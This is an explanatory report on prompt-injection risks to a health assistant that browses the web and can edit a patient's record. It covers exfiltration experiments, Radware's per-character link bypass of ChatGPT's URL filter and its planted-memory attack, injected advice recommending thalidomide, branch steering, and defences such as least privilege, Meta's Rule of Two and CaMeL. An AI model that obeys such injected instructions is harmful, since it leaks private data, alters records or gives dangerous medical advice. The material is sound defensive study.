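At an invented rate of once every five years, λ is 0.2 per year. The chance of the dangerous situation arising is about 0.05% if someone restores the entry after a day, and 63% if nobody restores it for five years. Slow discovery therefore makes the same deletion more than a thousand times as likely to lead to that situation.

An allergy missing from the record doesn't always lead to harm, because the patient may mention it or a pharmacist may have a separate note of it. But if the patient is unconscious or too confused to mention it, the record may be the doctor's only source of information.

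A deletion is also hard to notice. A doctor may question a false entry, such as a medicine that makes no sense for the patient, but a record with its penicillin allergy entry deleted looks like the record of someone without the allergy. The prescribing software gives no warning, and the doctor may take that as a sign that the drug is safe.

A leak can do more harm than a deletion. The leak of a psychiatric history could change someone's life, while losing the entry for a course of tablets that ended years ago would hardly matter. But a developer who thinks of security mainly as keeping data private will protect the wrong part of this patient's record.

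### Evidence on leaks

There is good experimental evidence that an agent can leak data through browsing alone. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent that could only search a company's internal files and fetch text from websites. The files contained a secret about an invented project. The researchers then put an injected instruction on a web page about artificial intelligence, in white text on a white background.

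The user asked only for a summary of the page. The injected instruction was to look up the secret, add it to a web address on the attacker's server and open that address. If the agent followed it, the secret appeared in the server's log. The agent used the same tool to read the attacker's page and to send the data out, so a builder couldn't have prevented the leak by removing an email tool.

The researchers wrote 89 versions of the attack and presented each in 12 forms, including the original wording, a translation into Hindi and several encodings. This gave 1,068 attempts on each of 28 models. Success rates ranged from 0% to 72.4%:

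| Model | Attempts that leaked the secret |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4 and four others | 0% |

Leak rates varied widely between models, and 15 of the 28 leaked the secret in fewer than 2% of attempts. Model size didn't explain the differences. The larger version of Hermes 4 leaked far less often than the smaller one (0.1% against 6.0%), but the larger Qwen3 model leaked much more often than the smaller one.

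The original wording of the instruction worked best, succeeding in just over 12% of attempts across all models. Disguising it mostly made the attack weaker, and encodings that had once been effective now failed. Several of the most successful versions relied on tricks that had been public since 2023, so an attacker needs little originality, at least against the weaker models.

These rates could be too high or too low for a real assistant. Rall and colleagues favoured the attacker by sending the agent straight to the malicious page and giving it no protection beyond the model's own training. But they tried each variant only once, and a real attacker can try repeatedly. A rate of zero also applies only to the 1,068 attempts in this test, none of which the researchers tailored to a particular model.

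An attack's success also depends heavily on the set-up. In the medical experiment by Qiu and colleagues, an early-2025 or older version of DeepSeek-V3 emailed the user's conversation to the attacker in every attempt. In the test by Rall and colleagues, a slightly later version of that model leaked the secret in only 1.4% of attempts. The two agents had different tools and read different injected instructions, and either difference could account for much of the gap, so a builder can't assume that a model's score in one agent holds for another.

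Leaks have also affected ChatGPT, a widely used product. *ZombieAgent*, published by the security company Radware in January 2026, describes attacks on ChatGPT through emails and shared files. OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a link that an attacker supplied. Radware got around this by supplying a ready-made link for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened these links unchanged, in an order that spelled out the private data. The attack could take data from the user's chat history and from connected services such as Gmail.

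### Evidence on planted memories

Radware also used ChatGPT's memory to make an attack persist. The user shared a file containing an injected instruction, and ChatGPT saved two rules from it to memory. Under the first rule, each time the user sent a message, ChatGPT looked for a particular email from the attacker and followed the instructions in it. Under the second, it saved any sensitive information the user mentioned. The rules still applied in new conversations, so the user had to share the file only once.

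OpenAI had tried to keep these features apart by preventing ChatGPT from using its memory in a conversation after it had used a connected service such as Gmail. But Radware found that ChatGPT could still use them in the reverse order, reading the planted rule from memory and then opening the attacker's email. Builders who separate two abilities should check that the separation holds in both orders.

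Radware's report also says, in a single sentence, that the researchers demonstrated "manipulating stored medical history and causing harmful, misleading medical advice." It doesn't say what the history contained, how they changed it, what advice followed or how often the attack worked. The sentence comes in a passage on ChatGPT's memory, so the altered history was almost certainly saved notes and not a provider's record. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* mentions data manipulation in general but adds no medical example.

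The underlying weakness was real. Radware, which sells security products, says it reported the weakness in September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within days, and OpenAI fixed the weakness on 16 December. This is good evidence that an outsider could plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT, but weak evidence that one could plant false medical facts. It also doesn't show that a web page could have planted either, because the memory attack arrived in a file the user had chosen to share.

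### Evidence on dangerous advice

Lee and colleagues report the most alarming figures on medical advice, in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025. They wrote 12 six-turn conversations between a patient and a chatbot. At the third turn, when the patient asked about treatment, the researchers' software injected an instruction into the patient's own message. They counted the attack as successful if the model recommended an unsafe or inappropriate treatment at the next turn.

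Some of the injected text promoted red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone with arguments tailored to the patient's condition. The rest cited invented research or guidelines to support more dangerous treatments, such as thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. Thalidomide can cause severe birth defects.

The researchers ran each conversation three times on three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The injections succeeded in 102 of 108 trials, or 94.4%. Without an injection, the same conversations produced the unwanted recommendation in 4 of 108 trials. All six failed injections were among the 36 trials on Claude, and they included all three of its trials involving thalidomide. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the bad recommendation persisted at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety.

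The paper's breakdown by harm level is inconsistent. It reports 33 successes in 36 trials at the highest level but lists five scenarios there, which would make 45 trials. At the middle level, it reports 42 successes in 45 trials but lists only four scenarios. The paper may have swapped the two sets of figures. Both rates are above 90%, so a swap would not change the overall finding.

In October 2025, the researchers tested the thalidomide scenario on larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. The true rates are uncertain because there were so few runs, and even five out of five is compatible with a long-run rate as low as about 48% (95% confidence interval). Even a 48% rate would be far too high for a drug that pregnant patients must not take.

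The attacks in both the main experiment and the follow-up altered the user's message instead of coming from a web page. The follow-up imitated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, which changed the message before it reached the model. This is called a client-side attack because it happens on the user's device. The model received the attacker's words as if the patient had typed them, and developers train models to give a user's words more authority than a web page's.

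An attack through a web page would probably succeed less often. Chen and colleagues found that direct attacks on medical agents generally worked better than indirect ones. The study by Lee and colleagues therefore shows how badly a model can advise once it accepts the attacker's text, but not how often it would accept that text from a page. The study also measured only advice. The models had no health record to change, and no real patient acted on what they wrote.

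For web pages, the false-information test by Qiu and colleagues is closer to the example, because their agents often repeated made-up claims from pages that contained no instructions. An attacker who wants the assistant to give bad advice may only need to publish a convincing false claim.

### Evidence on the other harms

The evidence is thinner for the harms that rank highest and lowest in the table. For false entries, the best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that medical agents most readily accept changes that look clinically plausible. Adding a supplement to a medication list would probably look just as plausible to a model.

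There are examples of attackers trying to delete data through pages on the public web, but none against health records. Unit 42 found one page with a hidden instruction to delete the reader's database and another with a command to erase all of a computer's files. These pages are evidence of what some attackers wanted, but not that any agent obeyed or that a model would treat an allergy entry the same way as a database.

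An injection that cancels an appointment or messages a clinician would work the same way as the attacks researchers have tested, by getting the model to make a tool call that the user didn't ask for. Sending a false message to a doctor is technically close to sending a stolen conversation to an attacker, which the agents in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues often did. But the success rate could be higher or lower. A model may refuse less often when told to write to the patient's own doctor than when told to email a stranger.

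### What surveys of the web have found

Experiments show what could happen if an agent reads a malicious page, and surveys of the web help show how often it would come across one. Khodayari and Acharya's crawl found injections on about 8 pages in every million, and three security teams published their own findings in 2026.

Google's threat-intelligence teams searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known phrases. They used Google's Gemini model to sort the matches by intent and had people check the results. Unit 42 drew on its own security monitoring and described 12 cases in detail. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security company Forcepoint, presents ten examples from live sites. The Google and Forcepoint reports came out in the same week of April, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt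 injection is taking hold in the wild*.

| Survey | Where it looked | Injections counted | Share aimed at theft or destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and Acharya | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus two other sources | 15,387 | At most 1.1% |
| Google | An archive with 2–3 billion pages a month | No count published | No share published; few attempts at theft |
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | 12 described, no total published | 14.2% for destruction of data |
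| Sewani | Live websites | 10 | No share; a selection of malicious examples |

The 1.1% figure combines the 13 attempts at data theft and the 157 destructive or similar commands in Khodayari and Acharya's data. It may still overstate the threat to patients, because nine of the 13 theft attempts were aimed at the developer's instructions to the model and only four at other secrets.

That study gives no single figure for the share of injections that are malicious. Its categories can't be added up to get one because they overlap, which brings their combined total to more than 20,000. The largest category, with 8,894 injections, covers attempts to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. The researchers class these as offensive, but many also appear to be site owners' defences against automated copying. Counting them all as malicious gives a share of at least 58%, while counting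 only theft and destruction gives about 1%. For health records, the lower figure is more informative, because an assistant that writes random numbers instead of a summary does the patient little harm.

Unit 42's share for data destruction is much higher, probably because a security company's monitoring picks up more suspicious pages than a broad crawl does. The next most common hostile aim it found, at 9.5%, was to get content such as a scam advert past an AI moderator. Together, the two aims account for nearly a quarter of its findings, but nobody can tell how many pages that is without the total.

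Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and most were crude. Its researchers saw little sign that attackers had taken up the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. They also found commands to delete the files on a user's computer, but thought these commands were unlikely to work. However, detections in Google's malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the increase could be a few pages or many. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

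Many injections stay online for a long time. Khodayari and Acharya checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the affected pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. They also found that injections were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, so an assistant that gets its drug information from large, established sites should encounter fewer of them.

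### Who would attack a health record

Money is the clearest motive for injections that target an agent's judgement. Khodayari and Acharya counted 1,521 attempts to improve the reputation of a product, page or person, including 1,040 that promoted content or products. Unit 42 found pages that tried to make agents buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid service or send $5,000 to the attacker.

A seller of supplements has an obvious reason to try the same on health assistants. The seller only needs the assistant to recommend the product or add it to the patient's medication list, and doesn't have to steal anything. Models may also be prone to following these suggestions. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the attack succeeded in all 45 trials of the red ginseng scenarios, although the injected text again appeared in the user's message. Even if the seller means no harm, a supplement could be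 dangerous for someone taking warfarin.

Data theft could also be profitable, since criminals could use stolen records for fraud or blackmail. The surveys found very little of it, perhaps because few agents had access to private records when the researchers collected their data. It may become more common as more people connect their records to assistants that browse the web.

Deleting an allergy from a stranger's health record earns the attacker nothing. An extortionist could threaten to damage records, but would have to tell the victim, who would then know to check. That leaves vandals and people with a grudge. An abusive former partner, for example, might know about the allergy and send the patient a link to a page written solely to get it deleted. A broad survey of web pages would almost certainly miss such a page, because the attacker has no reason to make it easy for anyone else to find.

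A patient could also be hurt by accident. Some site owners write destructive commands to punish software that copies their pages, which appears to be the purpose of the command to erase files that Unit 42 found. Its author may never have thought of health records, but an agent that reads the page while running an errand for a patient would receive the same command.

### From counts to a likelihood

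For a rough estimate of the background risk, suppose the assistant opens five pages a week, or 260 a year, and that these resemble the pages in the crawl by Khodayari and Acharya. At 8 affected pages per million, the chance of opening at least one page with an injection is about 0.2% a year. If 1.1% of those injections are intended for theft or destruction, the chance of encountering one is about 1 in 43,000 a year. If the model then follows the injection 3.9% of the time, the rate for plain text in their tests, the result is roughly one case per million patients a year.

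Even that case might not damage the record, since a command to erase a computer's files has no effect on a FHIR server. But the survey's counts are minimums. The 3.9% rate also comes from summaries, and agents with tools may behave differently.

The assumption that the assistant opens ordinary pages matters more than either of these, because attackers choose where to put their text. If one of them gets a page near the top of the search results for warfarin and a common antibiotic, thousands of patients' assistants could open it in a week, and the average for the whole web would not measure their risk. The estimate describes the risk from injections not aimed at health assistants, so it can't be used to predict a deliberate attack on them.

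Promotional advice is probably the most likely harm today, because sellers already have the motive and the method. The silent deletion is much less likely but could be fatal, and an attacker needs only one well-placed page to make it common among the people who find that page. A builder who ranked the harms in the table by current frequency alone would leave the delete permission in place.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Sewani said that the impact of an attack grows with the AI's privileges and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is "low-risk". That rating is too optimistic for medicine, where a false summary can also do serious harm.

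None of these surveys documents a web page altering a real person's health record. The closest is Radware's sentence about stored medical history, which concerns a demonstration by researchers on ChatGPT's memory. Unit 42 found scam adverts with hidden text on the web, but it knew of no confirmed case in which that text had fooled a deployed AI moderator.

The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Surveys of this kind find text on pages but can't show what agents did after reading it. A provider's server would record the deletion as a valid request from the patient's own app, and the patient might not look at the allergy list for years. By then the page could have changed or disappeared, leaving no obvious link between the missing entry and a past search for an antibiotic.

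## Limiting what the agent can reach while it browses

The developer of the example assistant can't control what strangers publish or rely on the model to ignore every injected instruction, but can limit what the assistant is able to do after it reads a malicious page. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to cap an agent's permissions at those of its user and then reduce them as far as they can. The deleted allergy showed that the cap alone isn't enough, so the protection has to come from the further reductions.

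The table applies six of them to the example assistant, one at a time.

| Restriction | Harms it stops | Harms it leaves | Cost to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Deleted allergy, false entries, cancelled appointment | Leaks, bad advice, planted memories, false messages to clinicians | Has to update the medication list by hand |
| Scopes for single resource types | Deleted allergy, changes to existing entries, cancelled appointment | False new medicines, leaks of whatever the assistant can still read, bad advice, planted memories, false messages | Little, until a task needs another type |
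| Access that expires with the task | Attacks on the record from pages opened at other times | Every harm during the task itself | Has to approve access for each task |
| No browsing in a session that holds the record | Changes and leaks that a page triggers directly | Bad advice, and anything that passes between the sessions | Less personal research, or two sessions for one task |
| A list of permitted sites | Attacks from the attacker's own pages, and leaks to the attacker's own server | Comments, adverts and errors on permitted sites, leaks through messages | No answer if the permitted sites lack one |
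| Blocked outgoing links | Leaks through web addresses | Changes to the record, bad advice, planted memories, leaks and false reports through messages | Fewer sources to open and check |

### Narrowing the token

Read-only access is the easiest restriction to justify, because the record server enforces it whatever the model does. The patient has to type a new medicine into the list, but that takes only about a minute. The main gap is that the agent can still send a clinician a false report through the message tool. A developer who makes the record read-only should therefore also remove that tool or limit it to writing drafts for the patient to send.

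If the developer wants to keep the list feature, the token can still be much narrower than it is now. The antibiotic task needs these scopes:

| Resource type | Scope | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AllergyIntolerance | `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs` | The assistant reads allergies and never changes them |
| MedicationRequest | `patient/MedicationRequest.crs` | It reads the list and can add to it, but can't edit or remove anything |
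| Observation | None, or `patient/Observation.rs` | Only needed if the assistant should consider the latest INR |
| Appointment | None | The task doesn't involve visits |

With this token, an attacker's page can no longer make the agent remove the penicillin allergy or mark the warfarin as stopped. It can still make the agent add a false medicine to the list, because the scope permits new entries whether they are true or false. The provider's server also may not offer create permission separately from update permission, in which case the developer can't get this token.

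A developer can give the agent tools that do less than its access token permits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a booking assistant that looks up free times in a calendar without seeing event descriptions, because a stranger's invitation could contain an injection. A health assistant could similarly receive the substance and status of each allergy without the free-text notes. The developer could also replace the general tool for writing to the record with one that can only add a single medicine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a design in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads anything, and ordinary software switches off the rest.

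### Ending access with the task

An assistant that keeps its access to the health record for months still has it when the patient asks about recipes or train times. Suppose only 20 of the 260 pages it opens in a year belong to tasks that need the record. If access ended with each task, the other 240 pages, or 92%, could no longer affect the record directly. A false rule planted in the assistant's memory also could not affect the record until the patient next opened it.

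The remaining 20 pages would mostly be about medicines, and an attacker targeting people on warfarin would choose such pages. Expiring access therefore protects better against untargeted injections than against targeted ones. It also prevents background work, such as watching for a new INR result overnight.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Restricting one tool can fail because of what the other tools allow, so developers also need a rule for combinations of tools. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) describes the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who controls the content can make an agent with all three fetch the data and send it out. If the developer removes any one of the three, this theft fails. The example assistant has all three, and it can send data out through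 both messages and web addresses.

Willison defines the trifecta around stolen data, but an attacker can still delete the penicillin allergy entry if a developer removes only the channel to the outside. Suppose the assistant has no message tool and reads pages only from a stored copy of the web, so none of its requests reach an attacker's server. It still reads the injected instruction and holds a token that permits deletion. The attack works because the attacker doesn't need to receive anything. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all of the published attacks, usually by closing the route through which the data left. Closing that route would not have prevented the deletion.

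Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers the deletion as well. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Deleting an allergy counts as "change state", so the example assistant breaks the rule even if it cannot communicate externally. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

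The developer can satisfy the rule by giving up any one of the properties. Without C, the assistant reads both the web and the record but only drafts the new list entry. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant works this way, asking for confirmation before any booking and opening only addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself. Without B, the assistant researches the antibiotic in a browser with no saved logins and knows only what the patient types, so it is less useful to a patient who forgets to mention the warfarin. Without A, it can read and update the record but has to get its drug information from a source the developer has vetted.

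Meta also allows an agent to switch between these set-ups during a session. In its example, the agent browses first and gains access to internal systems only after its ability to communicate has been permanently turned off. With a health record, the write tool also has to stay off, because the page's text is still in the context when the record opens. To let the assistant update the list, the developer needs a fresh session whose context has never contained the page.

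Whether the separation works depends on what can pass between the two sessions. If the browsing session sends a written summary, the summary can contain an injected instruction. Restricting its output to one of four fixed words, such as "none", "caution", "avoid" or "unclear", prevents it from passing on an instruction. Shared memory would let instructions through again, as it did in Radware's attack on ChatGPT.

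Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against misinformation in the agent's answer. It counts such misinformation among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, but for this patient, dangerous advice is among the worst harms.

### Permitted sites and outgoing links

An agent loses little by being limited to a short list of permitted sites when the subject is medicines, because drug makers publish official leaflets. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume these leaflets contain no injections, since the industry is heavily regulated. They propose a leaflet chatbot in which the model only finds the relevant passages and the software displays them word for word. The patient then reads the official warning rather than the model's paraphrase, although the model could still miss a passage. An assistant that reads nothing else from the web does not process untrusted input (property A),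 so under Meta's rule it could keep both its access to the record and its write tool.

Longer lists of allowed sites are weaker because attackers can post on sites they don't own. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample policy for Amazon that also has to allow outside servers the site depends on, including an advertising domain. A developer who adds a health forum to the list will also let in its comments, and perhaps its adverts.

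Willison points out that data can leave through any web request, including one that loads an image, and through a link that the user clicks. To block these routes, the developer has to check the assistant's answers as well as its tool calls. Radware showed that allowing only ready-made links isn't safe.

An agent can also leak data through the helper agents it calls. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page with instructions in one-pixel type led the Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. Gemini then had a browser subagent, a second agent it controlled, send them to a malicious site. A developer who blocks the main agent's web requests also has to block those of every agent it can call.

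### A zero-trust design at a healthcare company

Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, applies restrictions of this kind to nine agents at a healthcare technology company. "Zero trust" is a security approach that grants no program access merely because it runs inside the organisation's network. The design has four layers:

1. **Isolation.** Each agent runs in a sandbox, which stops its commands from reaching the host computer or other agents.
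2. **A credential proxy.** A separate program holds the access keys and adds them to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees a key.
3. **A network allowlist.** Each agent can connect only to the outside addresses that its job requires.
4. **Prompt integrity.** The software marks who sent each message and labels outside content as untrusted, and written rules tell the model not to follow instructions in that content.

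The abstract presents this architecture as deployed in production, but the paper later calls the full four-layer version the "current migration target". By the third version of the company's virtual machines, in March 2026, the agents had a firewall, logs of outgoing traffic, filtered domain lookups and the written rules for the model. The paper lists the sandbox, the credential proxy and the network allowlist as part of that target. It also describes a 90-day deployment, although its dated steps run from 3 February to 11 March, a little over five weeks.

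Maiti measured the state of the machines but not how well they resist attacks. An audit agent found four serious faults on three of the nine machines, including 12 access keys in one agent's start-up file, and the company fixed all four the same day. Six machines had no findings above low severity, but some medium-severity faults remained open. The sandbox added 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is negligible next to the model's response time of 500–3,000 milliseconds. Maiti reports that labelling untrusted content reduced compliance with injected instructions in testing but gives no figure.

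According to the abstract, the defences also cover all eleven attack patterns from an earlier red-team study of similar agents. The body of the paper lists only nine as covered, with one more partly covered and one out of scope. The true number seems to be eight, because one of those nine is a case of agents helping each other, which needed no defence.

Even a complete version of this design might not stop an injected instruction from deleting the penicillin allergy from the patient's record. The agent could send the deletion from inside the sandbox, because the network allowlist has to include the record server and the proxy would add the patient's token as usual. Only the fourth layer addresses the instruction itself, and Maiti calls that layer the most brittle because it depends on the model's cooperation. A stronger rule could go in the credential proxy, which already checks each request's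 destination, size and frequency. A developer could make it also reject any request to delete or update an allergy.

### Separating the plan from the page

The restrictions so far reduce what the assistant can do for everyone, including the patient. Another family of designs keeps the tools but prevents a web page from choosing among them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base these designs on one principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, it must be impossible for that content to trigger a harmful action. They describe six patterns:

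| Pattern | How it works | On the antibiotic task |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | It could open the allergy list for the patient but couldn't interpret a web page |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | A page can't add a deletion but can alter what a planned call writes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document, and software restricts what it can return | A bad page can falsify only its own verdict |
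| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools, while another reads untrusted text and has none | The planner handles the page's answer without seeing it |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | The program sets the order of every step in advance |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes text from the context once the model no longer needs it | The assistant could drop the page before it writes to the record |

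The paper includes two medical case studies, the leaflet chatbot and a chatbot that passes symptoms to a doctor. In both, the attacker is the user, so neither covers an attack that starts on a web page and reaches a health record. The second case is still useful because the developer makes the model record symptoms in a rigid form with no open text fields, which leaves no room for an instruction.

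### CaMeL on the antibiotic task

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines the code-then-execute pattern with labels that follow each piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it. One model, the planner, sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. A second model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

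Suppose the patient types in the antibiotic's name and the dose from the pharmacy label. The planner might write this program, shown here in simplified form:

```
allergies = read_record("AllergyIntolerance")
medicines = read_record("MedicationRequest")
page      = search_and_open(new_drug, medicines)
verdict   = reader(page, allergies, medicines,
                   options = ["none", "caution", "avoid", "unclear"])
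if verdict == "none":
    add_medicine(new_drug, dose_from_patient)
else:
    tell_patient(verdict)
```

The planner writes the whole program before anyone opens the record or a web page. The program has no line that deletes anything, and nothing on a page can add one.

As the program runs, the interpreter labels each value with where it came from ("Sources") and who may see it ("Readers"). It lists the patient as the source of the dose, and the web as the source of the page's text and any verdict based on that text.

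The second model, the isolated reader, receives the injected instruction to delete the allergy and may well follow it. But it can't call tools, and the interpreter accepts only one of the four listed words from it.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a small function, called a policy, that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and then allows or blocks the call. In a banking example, the policy blocks a password change unless the new password came from the user. The health developer could require the name and dose of any new medicine to come from the patient or the provider. Both inputs pass this test, so the interpreter adds the antibiotic.

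The labels also cause a problem when the agent searches the web. The query contains the word "warfarin", which came from the patient's record, and the search provider isn't authorized to read it. A strict policy would block the search and end the task. The developer would have to make an exception, such as letting the agent send medicine names to one search provider without the patient's name or date of birth.

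The page still influences which branch the program takes. If it contains a false claim that the antibiotic doesn't interact with warfarin, the verdict is "none" and the program adds the antibiotic without a warning. CaMeL has worked as designed, since the patient asked for the check and the program contained both outcomes.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's protection against added actions comes from its structure, so it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker's text is. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tools, with no attacks. The agent completed 49 tasks, or 51%. They report no result for the same model without CaMeL, so this figure doesn't show how much CaMeL reduced task completion.

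Their breakdown shows part of the loss, however. Both CaMeL and the researchers' own extension blocked the plan in 17 tasks, or 18% of ordinary requests made with no attacker involved, because it broke a security policy. The share ranged from none of the 20 travel tasks to 6 of the 16 banking tasks. In another 22 tasks, the plan ran under both systems but didn't do what the user wanted. The researchers expect stronger planning models to reduce that number.

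Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the first tool call. This matters for health records, because a plan that breaks a rule halfway through may already have changed some entries. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order. The health developer could write:

AG(add_medicine ⇒ allergies_read)

AG means "in every state, on every possible path through the program", so the rule rejects any plan that could add a medicine before reading the allergies. In a test on security operations, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans that the researchers had made unsafe, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison shows what CaMeLoT adds, but it doesn't measure how often CaMeL fails in general, because the researchers chose most of the seven plans to break rules that CaMeL can't express.

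### When the agent uses a browser

CaMeL relies on tools with clear meanings, such as "add medicine". An agent in a patient portal clicks at positions on a screen, and a click at the same position might open a test result or cancel a visit. The planner would also have to write its program without seeing the screen.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) solves part of this problem with much longer plans, which prepare for many possible screens. At each stage, an isolated model describes the screen, another call checks whether a predicted condition holds, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for the office tasks in AgentDojo.

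The researchers tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. They used 109 tasks that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the protection. The protected agent completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% at least once in five attempts. The higher figure is useful only if someone can pick out the successful attempt, so the lower one is a better guide for an agent that edits a health record. Results depended mostly on the planner's quality, and models released since may do better.

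This version leaves out CaMeL's policies on data because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Foerster and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this gap through an attack they call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The agent's plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advert and arrived at the attacker's site. They then added two safeguards, a comparison with the page's code and a second model to check the first model's reading of the screen, but neither reliably stopped the attacks. They suggest that pharmaceutical companies, for example, could use such adverts to bring agents to their product pages.

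Meng and colleagues' ceLLMate is a Chrome extension that limits an agent by checking the requests the browser sends to websites. A request has a definite meaning, such as "place this order", whereas the position of a click reveals little. The check also applies however the agent reaches a site. When the researchers had earlier forbidden an agent to navigate directly to a site, it got there through a search engine.

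The website's developers publish an agent sitemap, a list that matches each type of request to an action. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model that receives only the task and the available policies selects the permissions the task requires. The user confirms them, and they stay fixed while the agent works. In the researchers' tests, the models selected permissions with over 94% accuracy. Meng and colleagues report that ceLLMate blocked the attacks in WASP, a benchmark of injections against web agents, and increased response times by 7.25–15%.

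In a patient portal, this would add the scopes that a login session lacks. The patient could allow only "add medicine", and the browser would refuse a request to remove an allergy even though the patient is logged in. The extension can also count requests, so the patient could allow only one addition.

ceLLMate adds no protection for actions missing from the sitemap, so the portal's supplier has to publish a complete one. The patient also has to name the sites involved, because ceLLMate grants no permissions for a vague request. "Check online whether this antibiotic is safe" would fail until the patient or developer chose a source. ceLLMate also doesn't track whether a web page caused a request, so it lets an allowed addition through even if the dose came from an attacker.

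### When the record needs a fact from the web

Separation is hardest to maintain when the task requires copying something from a page into the record. Suppose the patient has lost the pharmacy label and asks the assistant to look up the usual dose and enter it, but the page it finds gives double the correct dose. The page contains no injected instruction, so a model that ignores such instructions could still enter the wrong dose.

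In CaMeL, the plan would open the page, have the isolated reader extract the dose and pass it to the tool that adds the medicine. Each step is one that the patient asked for. The policy can then do one of two things:

- If it accepts only doses from the patient or the provider, it refuses this one and the task fails.
- If it also accepts doses from the web, the task succeeds and whoever wrote the page chooses the dose.

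Nikolaou and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user wants to message a colleague whose address appears in a chat channel. A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source rejects the plan, although the user wanted the message sent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also accept the limit. In their example, an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss, and a malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient but can rewrite the email.

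Strict formats for fields in the health record reduce the damage an injection can do. If the dose field accepts only a number, a unit and a frequency, an attacker can't store an instruction there for the next agent that opens the record, as they could in a free-text field copied from the web. However, a format check won't catch an incorrect dose that is properly formatted.

A range check catches some wrong doses. Software could reject any dose above the maximum in a trusted drug reference, which would stop a tenfold error but might accept a doubled dose that is safe for some patients but not for the patient being treated. If the developer has such a reference, the assistant should take the dose from it rather than from the web page.

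The system can also combine values from several pages, in line with the map-reduce pattern. For example, an isolated reader extracts a dose from each of five pages, and ordinary software takes the median. If an attacker controls two of the pages, the median still lies within the range of doses from the other three, but an attacker who controls three pages can set it. For an odd number of pages *n*, this method tolerates up to (*n* − 1)/2 bad ones. It assumes that the pages are independent, which is doubtful on the web, where sites copy from each other and one seller can run a dozen of them.

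The developer can often avoid the problem by changing what goes into the record. The relevant dose is the one the prescriber chose for this patient, which the assistant can get from the prescriber, the pharmacy or the label. The assistant needs the web only to look up the interaction with warfarin, and it can give the patient that finding, with its source, without adding it to the record.

The developer can also let web pages add warnings but not cancel warnings from trusted sources. If a page reports a danger, the assistant could refrain from adding the medicine and send the patient to a pharmacist. An attacker then couldn't use a page to remove a true warning, but could still cause a false alarm, and a patient who delays a needed antibiotic because of it may get sicker.

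Some tasks will still require the assistant to copy a value from the web into the record, such as the name of a travel vaccine that the patient received abroad and can identify only from a clinic's website. A policy on sources cannot establish whether that value is true. The remaining choices are to refuse the task or to have someone who can judge the value approve it before the assistant saves it.

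## Training the model and filtering the pages

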